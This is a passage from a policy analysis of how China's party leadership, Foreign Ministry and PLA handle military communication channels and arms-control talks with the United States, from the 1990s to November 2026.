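Fear could also weaken the informal contacts that partly make up for the lack of formal ones. An officer gains little by calling a friend in the Foreign Ministry to warn him about a test, and he might avoid such friendships while the party is punishing generals for forming cliques. Diplomats also have reason to be careful, since Xi dismissed their minister, Qin Gang, in 2023. This is a guess about how people behave under pressure, and the opposite effect is possible. If the purged officers were lying to Xi, their successors may tell him more of the truth.

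The loss of expertise is easier to see. Morris and colleagues think the removals have taken substantial operational experience out of the PLA's leadership just before its 2027 modernisation target. Some of the lost knowledge bears directly on arms control. Ju Qiansheng had commanded the Strategic Support Force, which ran the PLA's space and cyber operations until Xi dissolved it in 2024. He lost his seat in the legislature in August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). New regulations on officers in 2021 had already given more weight to "political standards" in promotions. An officer who owes his post to his loyalty is in a weaker position to tell Xi that a plan will alarm the Americans.

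Foreign governments have a stake in this because a state that communicates badly internally also tends to communicate badly with others. Casler and Jost (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, found this in India by comparing the signals the government sent before and after it reformed its institutions in the mid-1960s. Poor internal communication had garbled its messages to China in 1962. Jost advised that foreigners dealing with China today may have to speak to Xi in person, since the officials below him may not pass on what they hear. That advice is practical for a summit, but it would have been of little use in April 2001, when China's leader at the time, Jiang Zemin, was avoiding phone calls.

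## Who decides when military channels are cut and reopened?

The Chinese and American armed forces keep their own channels, such as standing calls, meetings and working groups, because their presidents cannot deal with every close pass between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft. On 5 August 2022, China cancelled three of these channels because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The Foreign Ministry, not the PLA, announced the cancellations. In November 2023, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed to restore all three.

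Cuts and reopenings of military channels are useful evidence about who controls the PLA's contacts with foreigners, because when China suspends talks, it usually announces the decision, gives a reason and hints at what would lead it to resume them. After a missile test, by contrast, outsiders see the result but have to guess who gave the order.

### What each channel does

| Channel | Who takes part | What they do |
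|---|---|---|
| Ministers' calls and meetings | The US defence secretary and the Chinese defence minister | State positions and approve further contacts |
| Calls between the top staff officers | The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the chief of the CMC's Joint Staff Department | Explain what their forces intend |
| Theatre commanders' calls | The head of US Indo-Pacific Command and the head of a PLA theatre command | Talk about forces that operate near each other |
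| Defence Policy Coordination Talks | A US deputy assistant secretary and a deputy director of the Office for International Military Cooperation | Review policy and plan exchanges |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings | Mostly naval and air officers | Go over encounters at sea and in the air |
| Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group | US defence officials and officers from the Office for International Military Cooperation | Work out how to reach each other in a crisis |

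Only the calls could help within hours of a collision. The two defence ministries have had a dedicated telephone link since 2008, but it helps only if someone in Beijing answers and has permission to talk.

The maritime meetings work more slowly. Officers check the past year's encounters against the Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters, a 2014 memorandum on how ships and aircraft should act when they meet. If they notice that pilots in one area keep flying too close, someone has to take the complaint back to the commander there.

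The Office for International Military Cooperation staffs the Chinese side of both the policy talks and the crisis group, but it commands no ships or aircraft. American officials therefore pressed hard for a call with a theatre commander, who does command them.

### Cuts before Pelosi's visit

China usually suspended military contacts over US arms sales to Taiwan. In October 2008 the George W. Bush administration announced a package worth about $6.5 billion, and China called off a series of military visits. The next policy talks took place in Beijing in February 2009. China suspended visits again in January 2010, when the Obama administration announced another $6.4 billion in sales, and Robert Gates went to Beijing a year later to repair relations. The Defence Ministry and the Foreign Ministry both announced the 2010 suspension, so neither was concealing it from the other.

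Washington has also cut back military contacts. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, sharply restricted them after the EP-3 collision in 2001, and in 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise off Hawaii. Channels can also lapse through neglect. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that most of the more than 90 channels between the two governments went dormant during Donald Trump's first term, according to *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025).

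In September 2018 Washington imposed sanctions on Li Shangfu, the general in charge of the PLA's equipment, for buying Russian fighters and missiles. China called the head of its navy home from a visit to the United States and postponed talks between the two joint staffs. The dispute mattered again in March 2023, when Li became defence minister with the sanctions still in force.

### The list of 5 August 2022

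Pelosi landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022 and left the next day. On 4 August the PLA began large exercises around the island and fired ballistic missiles, some of them over it. The Foreign Ministry published eight countermeasures on 5 August. The first three cancelled the theatre commanders' talks, the Defence Policy Coordination Talks and the meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. The other five suspended climate talks and cooperation on returning illegal migrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, cross-border crime and drugs.

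Soldiers, police, prosecutors and climate negotiators have no common superior below the party leadership, and the Foreign Ministry cannot give orders to any of them. Someone above all of these agencies must have approved the combined list and told the diplomats to read it out. The PLA may have proposed its own three items, or even welcomed them, but it did not decide alone when to announce them or what to put beside them.

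The diplomats and the officers did not contradict each other afterwards, though they may have done so over the Kitty Hawk. Three days later, the Defence Ministry's spokesman defended the cancellations as a necessary warning. The government had also had time to prepare, because newspapers had been reporting Pelosi's plans since July.

China had closed three regular military channels with the United States, but the closures did not include the telephone link, the defence attachés or the defence ministers' meetings. It kept the ministers' meetings, which were occasional, for use when the leaders wanted them. On 22 November 2022, eight days after Biden and Xi met in Indonesia, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, met his Chinese counterpart at the time, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia.

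A series of close encounters between the two armed forces followed the cuts, but not all of them can be blamed on the cuts. The Pentagon later counted more than 180 risky interceptions of its aircraft in the two years to October 2023, more than in the previous decade. That count begins in 2021, when the maritime meetings were still taking place.

### The refusals of 2023

The occasional channel between the two defence chiefs also closed in February 2023. Austin asked to speak to Wei on the day an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, and the Defence Ministry said it had declined because Washington had not created the "proper atmosphere". In May China turned down a meeting between Austin and Li Shangfu at a conference in Singapore, where the two men only shook hands at dinner. Secretary of State Antony Blinken asked in Beijing that June for military contacts to resume, but left without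 an agreement.

China attributed its refusal to American sanctions, including those that kept Li from visiting the United States, according to Fortune (2023). The Pentagon replied, correctly, that the sanctions did not prevent him from meeting Austin in a third country. But China's complaint was about standing as much as travel, because agreeing to meet while its minister was under sanctions would have more or less meant accepting them.

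Li's position explains quite well why the ministers' meeting was refused, but not why the theatre commanders could not talk or the maritime officers could not meet. He took no part in those channels, which had closed in the dispute over Taiwan before he became minister. China removed him from office on 24 October 2023, which resolved the difficulty without either government having to give way.

The mood was already changing by then. The Pentagon sent Cynthia Carras, its China country director, to the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference that the PLA helps to host in Beijing at the end of October. When asked how senior the American representatives were, a Defence Ministry spokesman said that the participants' ranks were less important than what they discussed, although the PLA had been refusing the US defence secretary's calls.

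### From the summit to the commanders' call

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed to resume high-level military communication, the policy talks, the maritime meetings and calls between theatre commanders. The last three were the ones the Foreign Ministry had cancelled.

The PLA then restored them one at a time:

| Date | Contact |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2023 | General Charles Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, speaks by video with Liu Zhenli of the Joint Staff Department |
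| 8–9 January 2024 | Defence Policy Coordination Talks in Washington |
| 3–4 April 2024 | Maritime working group in Honolulu |
| 16 April 2024 | Austin speaks by video with the new defence minister, Dong Jun |
| 31 May 2024 | Austin and Dong meet in Singapore |
| 10 September 2024 | Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command speaks with General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command |

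American officials also reported far fewer risky interceptions starting around the time of the summit. The maritime officers did not meet until April, so their meeting could hardly have caused the change. More likely, somebody senior had told Chinese pilots to fly differently. Admiral Dennis Blair had noticed a similar improvement when American flights resumed after the EP-3 collision.

The last item, talks between commanders, took almost ten months and needed another push from above. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Xi and Zhang Youxia, then the CMC's senior vice-chairman, in Beijing on 29 August 2024, and the two governments then announced that the commanders would talk. Semafor reported that Drew Thompson, who studies US–China military relations, thought Zhang's willingness to meet Sullivan showed that China was ready to "meaningfully re-engage" with the Pentagon.

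In July, between the ministers' meeting and the commanders' call, China suspended arms-control talks with the United States over US weapons sales to Taiwan, but the PLA's channels stayed open. If the military had been reluctant to talk and the diplomats willing, it would have been more natural for the military channels to close and the arms-control talks to continue.

In a March 2026 assessment of Biden's foreign policy, the Carnegie Endowment listed better crisis management among the gains from resuming military contacts. The interceptions support this, but they also show that the gain came much more from a decision in Beijing than from the meetings themselves.

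In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin at a gathering of defence ministers in Laos. The Defence Ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called it the first breakdown in a year. Beijing seems to have chosen a protest that would do China little harm, since it meant refusing one conversation with a man who had two months left in his job. Biden and Xi had met in Peru only a few days before, so the refusal could also mean that the Defence Ministry was defying the leadership's more conciliatory mood, but this seems less likely.

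### The channels since Trump's return

Dong first spoke with Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, by video in September 2025. Later that month Dong received a bipartisan delegation from the US House of Representatives, the first to visit Beijing in six years. Its leader, the Democrat Adam Smith, told Dong he wanted to "open up the lines of communication", particularly on military matters, according to the Indian news site ThePrint.

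Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. The Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV reported that Hegseth met Dong in Malaysia straight afterwards and announced that they had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and deescalate any problems". Most of the channels already existed, though, and several were in use.

The nineteenth round of the Defence Policy Coordination Talks followed in Washington on 15 and 16 December. Alvaro Smith, a deputy assistant secretary, told Major General Ye Jiang of the Office for International Military Cooperation that his department wanted a wider range of contacts with the PLA, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*. (The Trump administration now calls the Pentagon by that name.)

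A day or so later Washington announced about $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, far more than the packages that had led China to break off contacts in 2008 and 2010. China sanctioned American defence companies and held another large exercise around the island. Yet in May 2026 Hegseth accompanied Trump to Beijing, the first US defence secretary in decades to join a president on a state visit to China, according to Pearls and Irritations' *What does Pentagon chief Hegseth’s presence in China say about Trump’s military agenda?*. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University expected China to bring Dong into the summit in return. Suspending talks is evidently a choice, because an automatic PLA right to break them off over arms sales would have applied in this case.

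Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 produced a more specific promise that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The memorandum appears in an extra paragraph after the eight listed outcomes, together with a promise to keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemen.

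The promise appeared in the Foreign Ministry's account of the summit, as Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Diplomats were again announcing PLA business, this time the opening of a channel. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts looked like an effort to make the stability between the two leaders "more durable and institutionalized".

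The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Carras, by then principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side. Her counterpart was Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the Americas and Oceania bureau in the Office for International Military Cooperation. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relays the Pentagon's account, reports that the two sides discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, and agreed on the importance of "practical communication measures".

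China gave its account on 13 November, when a reporter asked the Defence Ministry's spokesman, Chen Xi, about the meeting. Chen named no participants but said the two sides had discussed how to carry out the presidents' consensus, strengthen communication and avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times (2026), a party-owned newspaper. The reporter also asked about rumours that Hegseth and the American commander in the Pacific might soon visit China. Chen said only that the two defence establishments were in touch about dialogues at different levels.

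The two accounts are compatible, but the Americans emphasized procedures while the Chinese emphasized obedience to what the leaders had agreed. Neither account mentioned the memorandum promised at the summit five weeks earlier. Two officials of this rank could certainly draft one, but they could not compel a theatre commander to take calls.

The Pentagon describes the working group as annual, but Chen called this its fourth meeting. The first took place by video in October 2020, so annual meetings would have made this the seventh.

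Two weeks later, the maritime officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. They held their second working group of 2026 and their annual session, reviewed how crews had followed the rules of behaviour, and settled the agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). The Chinese navy, like Chen, said the purpose was to carry out the consensus of the two heads of state. Chinese officials use this phrase so often that it proves little about any one meeting, but an officer who writes it is at least claiming the leaders' permission rather than the navy's own right to decide whom it talks to.

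### Does the PLA drag its feet?

There is a reasonable case that the PLA itself is the obstacle. In June 2010, just after China turned down his proposed visit, Gates said the PLA was significantly less interested in the relationship than the country's political leaders were. Hu Jintao's reported order to improve relations before Gates's later trip also suggests that the PLA had not been eager to do so.

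Some later episodes fit this view, and they began well before Pelosi's visit. In December 2020 PLA officers did not appear for a video meeting under the maritime agreement. The Chinese navy said the Americans were trying to force their own agenda on it. The following spring the Pentagon wanted Austin to speak to Xu Qiliang, then a vice-chairman of the CMC, because the defence minister commands no troops. The PLA insisted that he speak to the defence minister, his counterpart by title, and Austin had no call with any Chinese counterpart until April 2022. In May 2023 the Pentagon said China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for senior contacts since 2021.

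None of these refusals appeared on a Foreign Ministry list, and nobody outside China knows whether Xi approved them. A military bureaucracy could easily manage arguments over agendas and rank on its own. Such arguments are also what one would expect from officers who believe, probably correctly, that the Americans want the meetings more than they do.

The PLA did talk when it had a reason to. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called Li Zuocheng, the PLA's chief of the Joint Staff Department, to tell him that none was coming. Li took the call, although PLA officers stayed away from the maritime meeting that same autumn. Milley called again on 8 January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol, and Li took that call too.

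The Chinese side took the calls that offered it reassurance, but in February 2023 it refused one in which it would have had to explain a balloon. A general dislike of military channels would not produce this pattern. It could reflect the PLA's preferences or the leadership's, since both would find the February call unwelcome.

In the commanders' call of September 2024, Paparo urged the PLA to reconsider its dangerous tactics in the South China Sea, while the Chinese summary mentioned an in-depth exchange on issues of common concern. Both sides had arranged the call well in advance, and it showed that the line worked when nothing had gone wrong.

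Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Semafor that calls between American and Chinese officers have limited value in a crisis because superiors in Beijing must approve everything the PLA says, "at any level". If he is right, the PLA is slow to respond on these calls partly because it is strictly controlled. An officer who says nothing until he has instructions is being obedient, even though he looks obstructive to the American on the call.

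The party leadership probably decides whether a channel is open, while the PLA probably has some influence over how quickly it reopens and how useful it is. The timing of past contacts supports this view. Austin met Wei eight days after the leaders met in 2022, the staff chiefs spoke five weeks after the 2023 summit, and Hegseth saw Dong within a day or so of the 2025 summit. Military officials do not always wait for the presidents, as the ministers' call of September 2025 shows. But there is no clear public case since 2022 of the PLA keeping a channel shut for long after Xi had agreed to open it. The closest case is the commanders' call, but its ten-month delay has other possible causes, including Beijing's wish to have something left to offer Sullivan.

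### Why the line may be dead in a crisis

Beijing has used military channels to reward and punish as well as for safety, and the two uses conflict. Party control therefore helps a negotiator less than it would if the party wanted the channels mainly for safety.

Suppose Washington does something about Taiwan that China considers intolerable. China sends ships and aircraft to show its anger, and American forces move closer to watch them. A collision becomes more likely, which makes a call between commanders more valuable. But the leadership also wants a penalty that Washington will notice and that does China little harm. Cancelling the call is an obvious choice because the Americans value it. This is roughly what happened in August 2022, when the Foreign Ministry cancelled the commanders' talks on the second day of China's military exercises.

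Reopening a military channel is harder than closing it, because a defense minister who takes an American call a day after his government has announced its displeasure seems to be giving way. He will therefore want permission. During the balloon crisis, that permission would probably have had to come from Xi, who was not talking to Biden either.

Some Chinese officials go further and defend the risk itself. They have compared crisis channels to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed. They argue that if American surveillance flights near China are the real problem, making them safer only makes them easier to continue, so some fear is useful. The argument has some logic, but it depends on fear deterring people without causing a collision. The 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane, which killed the Chinese pilot Wang Wei, casts doubt on that.

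This isn't the only view in China. A military affairs expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said that regular dialogue could reduce miscalculation and that effective emergency mechanisms could keep unexpected incidents from escalating. The party-owned newspaper probably wouldn't have printed this if the leadership objected to it, at least in November 2026, when US-China relations were good.

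Regular meetings have some value even if China would cancel them when tensions rise. Officers learn whom to call and what the other side's terms mean. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, want similar practice for the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September. But habit only helps people who are allowed to talk, and it did not help Austin in February 2023, even though the telephone link was fifteen years old and was not on the list of cancelled channels.

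The promised memorandum could address part of this by naming the officer who answers calls, setting a time limit for replies, and exempting the emergency line from political suspensions. China could still cancel visits and policy talks in protest. The Chinese summary of the September summit contains no such terms. Even if the final text includes them, Xi could quickly set it aside, and the officer on duty would need to be very sure of his instructions before answering a call.

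## Who negotiates arms control for China, and what part does the military play?

China's Foreign Ministry negotiates arms control, but only the PLA and its scientists know the weapons in detail. In 1996 the leadership overruled the military and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests. China has accepted no comparable limit on its nuclear forces since, and in July 2024 the ministry broke off arms-control consultations with the United States.

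The evidence points more towards a policy that party leaders, diplomats and officers share than towards military secrecy, which outsiders often blame. The PLA still has considerable influence over what the diplomats can offer.

### What the ministry does and what it has to ask for

The Foreign Ministry set up its arms-control department in autumn 1997, while the government was cutting staff almost everywhere else. Sha Zukang, who had led China's delegation at the test-ban talks, became its head. Hsu (1999), in *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, described four divisions, for nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, conventional weapons and missiles, and general issues. The department's job was to build a consensus inside the government, turn it into an official position and negotiate treaties. The ministry describes the department's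 present duties in much the same way and names Sun Xiaobo as director-general.

The department needs help because most of China's nuclear expertise is in the weapons institutes. Their scientists began working on arms control in the 1980s, when American plans for missile defence made China's leaders want a position on the subject. General Qian Shaojun, a former commander of the nuclear test site at Lop Nur, ran the arms-control office of the defence science commission, which then oversaw weapons development. In 1998 he and his colleagues moved to the PLA's new General Armaments Department, which therefore probably had the PLA's largest group of arms-control specialists when it carried out the 2007 anti-satellite test.

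The Carnegie Endowment's *Chinese Reactions to the Indian and Pakistani Tests*, which draws on interviews from 1998, describes how China arrived at a position. The Foreign Ministry assigned tasks to institutes around the country, and a central task group coordinated the work and sent proposals to the top leaders. The PLA, which regarded the diplomats as weak on national security, supplied technical evidence and could object. But a Chinese diplomat said the PLA could not block the process, because leaders above both the ministry and the military made the final decision.

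The PLA had more control over what China revealed about its forces. Officers led the six or seven experts who drafted the 1998 defence white paper, even though diplomats had been among those calling for one. Gill and Medeiros found in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that the Foreign Ministry had little role in promoting military transparency.

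Secret arms sales show how badly the system could work. In 1988 China sold about 35 medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia. According to Lu Ning, a former Foreign Ministry official whom Gill and Medeiros cite, the ministry's American department had a draft of the guidelines for an international agreement restricting missile exports but did not know that another part of the ministry was negotiating a sale that ran counter to them. Leaders at the top of the Central Military Commission (CMC) formally approved such deals, bypassing the normal channels.

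The ministry had more success in 1997, when Foreign Minister Qian Qichen reportedly promised the Americans in private that China would stop selling anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran. Some Chinese manufacturers objected because they would lose money, but the CIA reported in 1998 that the sales had apparently stopped. By 1999 the Chinese and American governments seemed to disagree about whether the promise also covered missile technology.

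These studies describe the 1990s. Outsiders know less about how the PLA's specialists have worked with the diplomats since Xi Jinping's reorganisation.

### How China came to sign the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, negotiated in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions. It was a sacrifice for China because its weapons designers were still testing new warheads. According to Gill and Medeiros, this was the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to verifiable limits on its own weapons capabilities.

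The PLA and the weapons institutes argued that China was "not technically ready" for a nuclear test ban, though they did not oppose one in principle. The United States had carried out 1,032 tests to China's 45 (Sha, 2014, *US can untie the nuclear knot*), and it was spending heavily on ways to keep its warheads reliable without explosions. Chinese strategists feared that if the United States also built effective missile defences, China might lose its ability to retaliate.

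The Foreign Ministry argued that China's reputation as a responsible great power was at stake. It also expected a ban to discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons and help create the peaceful conditions that China's economy needed.

Some people did not take the side one would expect from their institution. Zou Yunhua, a PLA officer who served on the delegation in Geneva, wrote in 1994 that a test ban was "an inevitable development". Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that China would not sign unconditionally.

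The military lost the argument about signing the treaty, but it got time to test. China carried out six tests between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its usual rate. Meanwhile, its negotiators asked the treaty to exempt "peaceful nuclear explosions", those for civilian purposes. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that China proposed to regulate and verify these explosions instead of banning them. Gill and Medeiros thought this and other Chinese demands were probably meant partly to delay the treaty while the tests continued.

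In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop nuclear testing after one more test, and soon afterwards it gave up its main objections to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It carried out the last test in July and declared a moratorium on the 29th, in a statement that paid a long tribute to the soldiers and scientists who had built the country's nuclear weapons. It signed the treaty on 24 September.

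The defence science commission had also persuaded the Foreign Ministry to accommodate some of the PLA's concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Zou's own history, *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, notes that China held out until late in the talks over the possible abuse of on-site inspections, a natural worry for a military with secrets to protect, and over which countries had to join before the treaty took effect.

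Gill and Medeiros concluded from their interviews that the leadership accepted the ministry's case over the military's advice. This is good evidence that China's leaders can impose an arms-control treaty on the PLA, but they may have had less opposition to overrule than it seems. China had publicly promised in October 1993 to work for a treaty by 1996, so its leaders had probably decided to sign in principle before the negotiations began. If so, the officers were arguing mainly about timing and terms. China's weapons programme may also have been more advanced than foreigners thought. In 1999 the government said that its scientists had mastered smaller warheads and the neutron bomb in the 1970s and 1980s.

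The leaders were also under pressure from abroad. After France finished its tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended grant aid, and China's Central Asian neighbours had protested about the possible effects on their environment. In *Social States*, Johnston (2007) gives more weight to experience, arguing that Chinese officials accepted tighter limits as they spent more time in international security institutions. This may explain why the diplomats wanted the treaty, but it is less convincing about the leaders, who justified the decision by China's national interests, according to Gill and Medeiros.

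China has never ratified the treaty. Sha blames the United States, which has not ratified it either, and he is certain that China would ratify it if Washington did. In February 2026 the US government accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosion in June 2020. Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the charge "completely groundless", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Lin was presumably relying on what the PLA and the weapons institutes had told his ministry, so although his denial reflects China's official position, it is weak evidence of what happened at the test site.

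### A negotiator surprised by his own government

In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), Sha says that Beijing once changed its position without telling him. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members met in New York to decide how long to extend it. Sha had been working with American diplomats for an indefinite extension. Shortly before the conference, he says, he discovered that the government had decided to support only another 25 years. He had been abroad and "had no clue" that the other side had won the debate at home.

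He tried to reverse the decision. He told his superiors that many of the countries sponsoring an indefinite extension were developing countries friendly to China, and that the sponsors already had the votes to pass it. He also warned that a time limit would encourage other governments to use the 25 years to prepare their own nuclear weapons. Beijing then changed its position again.

Sha does not blame the PLA for the surprise. He says his opponents argued for fairness to countries without nuclear weapons, which sounds more like a diplomat's concern than a general's. A Chinese negotiator can evidently be out of touch with his government even when no military secret is involved.

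He was recalling these events 21 years later, in an account that casts him as the hero, and his dates are inconsistent. He said he had worked for the extension for almost three years as an ambassador abroad, but in his 2014 article he dated his appointment as disarmament ambassador to early 1995. Still, a chief negotiator has little reason to invent a story in which he did not know his own government's position.

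### Diplomats and officers in one room

Four months after Robert Gates, on a visit to Beijing, proposed a joint civilian and military dialogue, the United States and China held the first Strategic Security Dialogue in Washington. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2011) said the two governments had been discussing the idea for almost two years, and expressed hope that the dialogue would also improve coordination between civilians and the military inside China.

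China sent Vice Foreign Minister Zhang Zhijun and General Ma Xiaotian, a deputy chief of the General Staff, to annual talks with the United States. The American side included the deputy secretary of state, the Pentagon's top policy official and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said senior military leaders from both countries had never sat down together in these talks before, according to "The World and Japan" Database (2011).

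The meeting produced little in writing. The official list, "The World and Japan" Database's *China-U.S. Strategic and Economic Dialogue 2011 Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2011), has 48 entries. The entry on the security dialogue names the participants and calls the atmosphere "candid and constructive", but contains no commitment on nuclear weapons or any of the other subjects Gates had proposed. China had its own priorities, especially American arms sales to Taiwan and surveillance near China's coast.

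The dialogue continued until at least June 2016, when the sixth round took place in Beijing. The two sides also held smaller meetings between rounds. Executive Vice Foreign Minister Zhang Yesui led the Chinese side at one in May 2016, joined by Lieutenant General Ma Yiming of the CMC's Joint Staff Department, according to USC's *U.S.-China Intersessional Strategic Security Dialogue*. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, found little public reporting on what the 2016 meetings achieved.

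In June 2017 the Trump administration held a new Diplomatic and Security Dialogue with China, hosted on the American side by the secretary of state and the defence secretary. *China, US hold security talks* (Chen, 2017) reports that Yang Jiechi, a career diplomat, co-hosted for China and that the PLA's chief of joint staff also attended. This followed the pattern of the earlier talks, in which a diplomat led the Chinese side and a general joined him.

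These meetings were useful because they gave Chinese diplomats and officers a reason to agree on their answers beforehand and let each hear what the other told the Americans. But diplomats would not learn of an imminent missile launch from meetings held once or twice a year. The dialogue led to no known arms-control agreement. The two defence ministries produced the best-known safety document of the period, the 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air.

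Unofficial talks went further into nuclear matters. From 2004 to 2019, scholars, retired officers and serving officials met about twice a year in Beijing and Hawaii, with American government funding. The officials spoke in a private capacity. One of the Chinese partner organisations had ties to the PLA and the other to the Foreign Ministry. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) reports that officers from the PLA's missile force stayed away from the first few meetings, then sat silently against the back wall, and eventually took seats at the table and presented papers.

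From the late 2000s, members of the Chinese delegation often disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. After Barack Obama and Xi met in California in 2013, many of the Chinese delegates said they would advise Beijing to accept official nuclear talks, but it never did. The Americans suspended the meetings in 2019, partly for this reason and partly because China was sending less senior people. Santoro helped organise the dialogue, so he had an interest in finding it worthwhile, but he and Gromoll also reported that it failed to achieve one of its main goals.

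### The consultations of November 2023

Official arms-control talks finally took place in Washington on 6 November 2023, nine days before Xi and Joe Biden met near San Francisco. Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, and Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, led the American side. Both governments presented the meeting as one between diplomats.

Stewart asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical steps to reduce risks involving nuclear weapons and space. The American proposals included giving notice of missile launches. The Chinese account focused on existing agreements, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The following spring, American officials said that China had not responded substantively to their proposals and had declined a second meeting.

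China made its own proposal in February 2024, when Sun called on the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty promising not to use nuclear weapons first. China has made that promise since 1964, so the treaty would have required little change in its policy but a large one in American policy. It also would not have required the PLA to reveal how many missiles it had or where it kept them.

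On 17 July 2024 the Foreign Ministry announced that it had suspended discussions on another round of talks. Lin Jian blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan and said that the United States had to respect China's core interests if it wanted to talk. China had already avoided a second meeting for months, so the arms sales were probably not the whole reason. Beijing lost little by the suspension, since the talks had produced nothing it wanted and the PLA's own channels with the Americans stayed open.

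### Notice of a missile test

Two months later the PLA gave the United States advance warning of a missile launch, as Stewart had wanted China to promise to do. On 25 September 2024 it fired an intercontinental ballistic missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first publicly known test of this kind since 1980. The Defence Ministry announced the launch the same day, and Chinese state media reported that China had notified the countries concerned beforehand. The Pentagon confirmed it had received some advance notice and welcomed it, but Japan said it had received none.

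Someone in the Chinese system had considered the foreign reaction before the launch and prepared an explanation, both improvements on the anti-satellite test of January 2007. The coordination was still selective, as Japan's complaint shows. This was also an easier case than the 2007 test, because a missile headed for the open Pacific endangers ships and aircraft, and the United States was certain to detect it. If Washington had mistaken the launch for an attack, the result could have been catastrophic.

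The episode shows that the PLA will give notice of a sensitive launch when the leadership sees an advantage in doing so. The Foreign Ministry may not have been involved, because the PLA could have warned the Pentagon directly.

China and Russia are formally obliged to notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches under a 2009 agreement, which they extended in 2020. Military secrecy alone therefore cannot explain why China has no similar agreement with the United States.

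### The 2025 white paper

China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* on 27 November 2025. It was the government's first white paper devoted to arms control in twenty years, following those of 1995 and 2005. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era*, the main new feature was a chapter on outer space, cyberspace, artificial intelligence (AI) and technology control, subjects on which China wants to help write the rules.

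In the text carried by China Daily, the government repeated its familiar nuclear policy. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, keeps its forces at the minimum it thinks its security requires, and expects the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it joins in. The government also pointed to more than 20 multilateral arms-control treaties it had signed or ratified, but it did not say how many nuclear warheads China has. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 in 2024, about three times its estimate for 2020.

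A "minimum" without a number is hard for foreigners to check, since China can raise it without announcing a change of policy. Leaving out the number suits the PLA, but a white paper needs approval well above the PLA's arms-control specialists. Gill and Medeiros assumed that the leadership had cleared the thin defence white paper of 1998, and it very likely cleared the 2025 successor too.

### "Strategic stability" in 2026

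The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired on 5 February 2026, and the Trump administration wanted China to join any agreement that followed. The official in charge, Christopher Yeaw, was in Geneva later that month, where an American delegation met Chinese officials, according to Newsday. In April he said that Washington had given Russia and China "detailed proposals" on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

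Trump raised what he called "denuclearization" with Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May and said he received "a very positive response". Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit. He said the two presidents had agreed on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and two days later the White House adopted almost the same phrase.

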